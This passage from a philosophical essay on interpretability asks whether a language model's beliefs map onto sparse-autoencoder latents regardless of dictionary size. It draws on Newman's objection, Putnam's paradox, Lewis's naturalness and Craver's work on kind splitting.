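| Subspace that the candidate's directions span | Yes | How much of each subspace lies inside the other |
| Effect of intervening | Yes | How often the same intervention gives the same result |
| Cases covered | Yes | How many inputs activate one candidate and not the other |
| Number of latents | Not necessarily | How many latents it takes to produce a given effect |
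| Labels | Not necessarily | Whether readers match both sets of labels to the same texts |
| Boundaries between latents | Not necessarily | Where one latent stops being active and the next starts |

To compare subspaces, describe each one by perpendicular directions of length 1. Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ such directions for candidate $A$, and let the columns of $V$ do the same for candidate $B$. The share of $A$ that lies inside $B$ is

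$$s(A,B)=\frac{1}{k}\,\|V^{\top}U\|^2,$$

where the double bars mean that we square every entry and add up the results. In the tourist adviser, the broad latent's direction is an average of the two fine ones, so all of it lies in their plane, and the share is 1. In the other direction the share is ½, because the plane has two dimensions and the broad latent covers only one. The two candidates therefore have one direction in common, and the group has another of its own. In a real model, we would also have to watch the size of the groups. Any 768 independent latents span the whole of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, so two groups that large would match perfectly whatever they represented.

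Swaps are the easiest way to compare the effects of intervening on different candidates. We run a model on a prompt about Dallas and another about Oakland, copy the candidate's state from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a standard score for such tests, the proportion of swaps that have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm it supposedly follows. To test for invariance, we should compare the individual swaps as well as the scores. Two candidates could each succeed on 90 of 100 swaps but have no failures in common, so they would agree on only 80.

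For the cases they cover in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. They measure a mismatch by counting the inputs in one set but not the other. Suppose a broad latent for closed buildings is active on 100 texts, and three narrow latents in a larger dictionary are together active on 90 of those and on 10 others. The two candidates then differ on 20 texts, and their F1 score is 0.9.

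When Zhang, Lin and colleagues combine latents, they count only the inputs on which all of them are active. This works for "blue" and "square", but to compare a broad latent with the latents that replace it, we have to count the inputs on which any of them is active.

They also explain why labels can vary when nothing else does. Suppose a latent is active on pictures of tigers and on pictures of cars. We would call it polysemantic because we have two words for what it covers, even though the set of pictures that activate it is definite. In their view, whether a latent has several meanings depends on human vocabulary.

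Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy roughly the same subspace, even though they don't match one by one. Birardi and Paulo's groups of 21 and 458 latents redirected the model's answers about equally often. The weak thesis predicts both results, but neither study compares dictionaries of different sizes on all three properties that should stay the same.

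A candidate could pass on all three and still not be the occupant. The model's whole activation vector passes easily, because it is the same vector whichever dictionary we use to describe it. We should therefore look for the smallest candidate that passes. We also have to decide which changes of method it must survive, because probably nothing would survive every possible redescription.

### Why some structure is always there

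Bertrand Russell once held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. On this view, we know how its parts are related but not what the parts or relations are like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, showed that this would be almost no knowledge.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair up their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a drawing with a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group. Suppose someone says that any four objects have a structure in which the first is related to each of the others and no other pair is related. In the logic Russell used, a relation is just a set of pairs, so listing those three pairs gives us the relation. We can do the same for any other structure. If we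 are told that some relation gives the objects this structure, we therefore learn only that there are enough of them.

Newman argued that it doesn't help to require the relation to be real instead of a mere list of pairs. If we name the first object $a$ and the others $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the relation "named by letters of different alphabets" gives the required structure without being a mere list. He concluded that Russell had to allow some direct knowledge of a particular relation, such as being causally next to something.

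Functionalists have to take this objection seriously because, as Champagne's *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* explains, it applies to Ramsey sentences. A Ramsey sentence for the museum belief is true if there are states related in certain ways. If any relation counted, the sentence would be true of any system with enough parts, including a bucket of water. Lewis's version is safer because it requires the relation to be causal. But it still requires only some *state* with the right causes and effects, and we can define states in very strange ways.

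Hilary Putnam and John Searle used this freedom to argue that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), philosophers presumed that stricter causal requirements would block such arguments. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, we can match any network perfectly with any algorithm, even under interventions, if we may use any function to relate the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

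As a rough illustration, suppose that every text gives a model a different activation vector and that the model can produce any of the relevant plans. We define a "museum state" with a lookup table that lists every vector and marks it "on" if its text reported the Monday closing. This gives the state the right causes. To give it the right effects, we define "switching the state on" as replacing the vector with another "on" vector that leads the model to plan for Tuesday. The state now passes our tests whatever the model does between reading the text and making the plan, because we built the right causes and effects into the definitions.

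If such states counted, the strong thesis would be hard to reject, since we could find an occupant for almost any role by choosing a suitable table. Allowing only linear functions excludes the table, so the proof fails. But accepting only single directions as states would be too strict, because it would exclude the angle on the weekday circle, which some models use.

### Naturalness in activation space

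Putnam made a similar argument about words. Suppose a word refers to whatever makes our total theory of the world true. If the world contains enough things, there is always some way to assign them to our words that makes the theory true, so the theory could hardly be false. Someone might reply that words must also have the right causal connections to things. Putnam answered that this reply is just more theory, and we can reinterpret "causal connection" too.

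Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating this argument and rejects its conclusion as incredible. He says an assignment must actually respect a constraint, and that Putnam's answer confuses this with making our sentences about the constraint true. Lewis favours naturalness as the constraint. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, like the coffee in his cup together with a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few reflect real similarities and differences, and these are better candidates for what our words mean.

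Lewis holds that naturalness comes in degrees. The basic properties of physics are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in basic terms. The best interpretation balances naturalness against making our theory true, and since nobody has fixed the balance exactly, some indeterminacy remains. Lewis accepts moderate indeterminacy, where the rival interpretations have much in common, as with Newtonian "mass". He rejects only the radical kind that makes almost any theory true.

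We could measure how natural a direction in activation space is by the length of its definition. In GPT-2, it takes 768 numbers to specify a direction, no matter how many texts we apply it to. A lookup table for 8 billion activation vectors needs at least 8 billion entries, about ten million times as many. A circle for the days of the week needs only two directions and a rule for reading the angle, so we can accept it by this measure while rejecting the table. But a broad latent needs 768 numbers and a pair of fine ones needs 1,536, which is too small a difference to settle which of them is the belief.

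Another measure is how the model itself reads the vector. Suppose that a later layer takes the inner product of the vector $h$ with a direction $w$. If we rotate the whole space by $R$, both change, but

$$(Rw)^{\top}(Rh)=w^{\top}h.$$

The result of the reading doesn't depend on how we set up the axes, although the individual coordinates do. In the tourist adviser, $w=(1,0,0)$, because later layers use only the first number. Neither dictionary contains this direction, but the broad latent is closer to it than the fine latents are (cosine similarity 0.88 versus 0.8). By this measure, the broad latent is more natural than the fine ones, but both dictionaries only approximate a state that is more natural still.

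Naturalness is a good answer to the lookup table case, and so to the most extreme version of the strong thesis. But a real model has many components that read the same vector in different directions, so several levels of detail may be natural in this sense. This leaves the kind of moderate indeterminacy that Lewis thought a sensible realist could accept.

### Lumpers and splitters in other sciences

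Craver argues that biologists and psychologists face a similar choice. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), he examines the popular theory that the properties of a natural kind go together because a mechanism keeps them together. On this theory, scientists should split a kind if it turns out to depend on two mechanisms, and lump two kinds together if they depend on the same one.

*Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* recounts the famous case of H.M., a patient whose hippocampus was removed from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He could then hardly form new memories of facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Neuroscientists now split memory into different kinds, with memory for facts and events separate from memory for skills.

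Craver objects that the rule is useful only if we can already tell when two mechanisms are of the same kind. No two brains are identical cell for cell, and every physical difference has some effect, so if we ignored none of these differences, every mechanism would be its own kind. To group mechanisms, we have to ignore some differences, and we need a reason for choosing which. Craver thinks this reason inevitably depends partly on what the investigator wants to explain or control.

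The same objection applies to the proposal that a model's later layers determine the right level of detail. Two activation vectors for closed museums will nearly always differ a little, and the difference will usually change some output probability, perhaps in the sixth decimal place. The model's processing doesn't determine how small a change has to be before we can ignore it.

Realists can reply that our interests only determine which question we ask, and the world still determines the answer. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, treats the kinds that psychologists study as nodes in causal networks, which exist whether or not anyone is interested in them. This is a good reply to the view that any classification is as good as any other, but it doesn't tell us how to divide a network into nodes. Suppose we look for the most connected node and find a broad latent with links to six later latents.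 If a larger dictionary replaces it with three narrow latents that have two links each, none of them stands out any more, although the network has not changed.

Someone asking about belief has less freedom than Craver's investigators to choose the relevant effects, because the belief role already specifies many of them. Borderline differences remain, but they make the occupant's boundaries vague rather than making its existence depend on a dictionary.

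### Do brains have the same problem?

Neuroscientists can't avoid these choices either. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe a circularity in how neuroscientists identify mental capacities. Psychologists use different tasks to measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. In one task, people must stop themselves from pressing a button when they get a signal. In another, they must press a button on the opposite side from where something appears. To check that the two tasks measure the same capacity, researchers can see whether both engage the same brain mechanism. But to decide which differences between mechanisms matter, and where one mechanism ends and another begins, researchers need to know which capacity they are trying to explain.

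One of their examples closely resembles feature splitting. The brain uses predictions to make sense of unclear images. It might do this by suppressing the signals that match the prediction, so that only the errors go forward, or by strengthening them. These are two different mechanisms when described in detail, but the same mechanism when described abstractly as using predictions to improve perception.

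Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is vicious, because researchers can revise their tasks, capacities and mechanisms in turn. Francken and colleagues also accept that there can be several legitimate ways to classify mechanisms, provided each respects the brain's causal structure. This is a version of the weak thesis. Interpretability researchers could work the same way, using a rough account of the belief role to find candidates, then using what they learn about those candidates to design better tests.

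Human beliefs may not correspond neatly to parts of the brain. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, thinks it is increasingly clear that our everyday mental categories won't match the brain's organisation, and names a new form of eliminativism as one possible response. Few of us would conclude that people have no beliefs just because neuroscientists can divide up the brain in several ways, so it would be inconsistent to conclude that a language model has none just because dictionaries of different sizes divide up its activations differently.

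The comparison doesn't show that models have beliefs, since we have much better independent reasons to attribute beliefs to people. But invariance is easier to test in a model. Researchers can copy a precisely chosen state from one run of a language model into another, then repeat the experiment with a different way of dividing up the same activity, neither of which neuroscientists can do with human brains.
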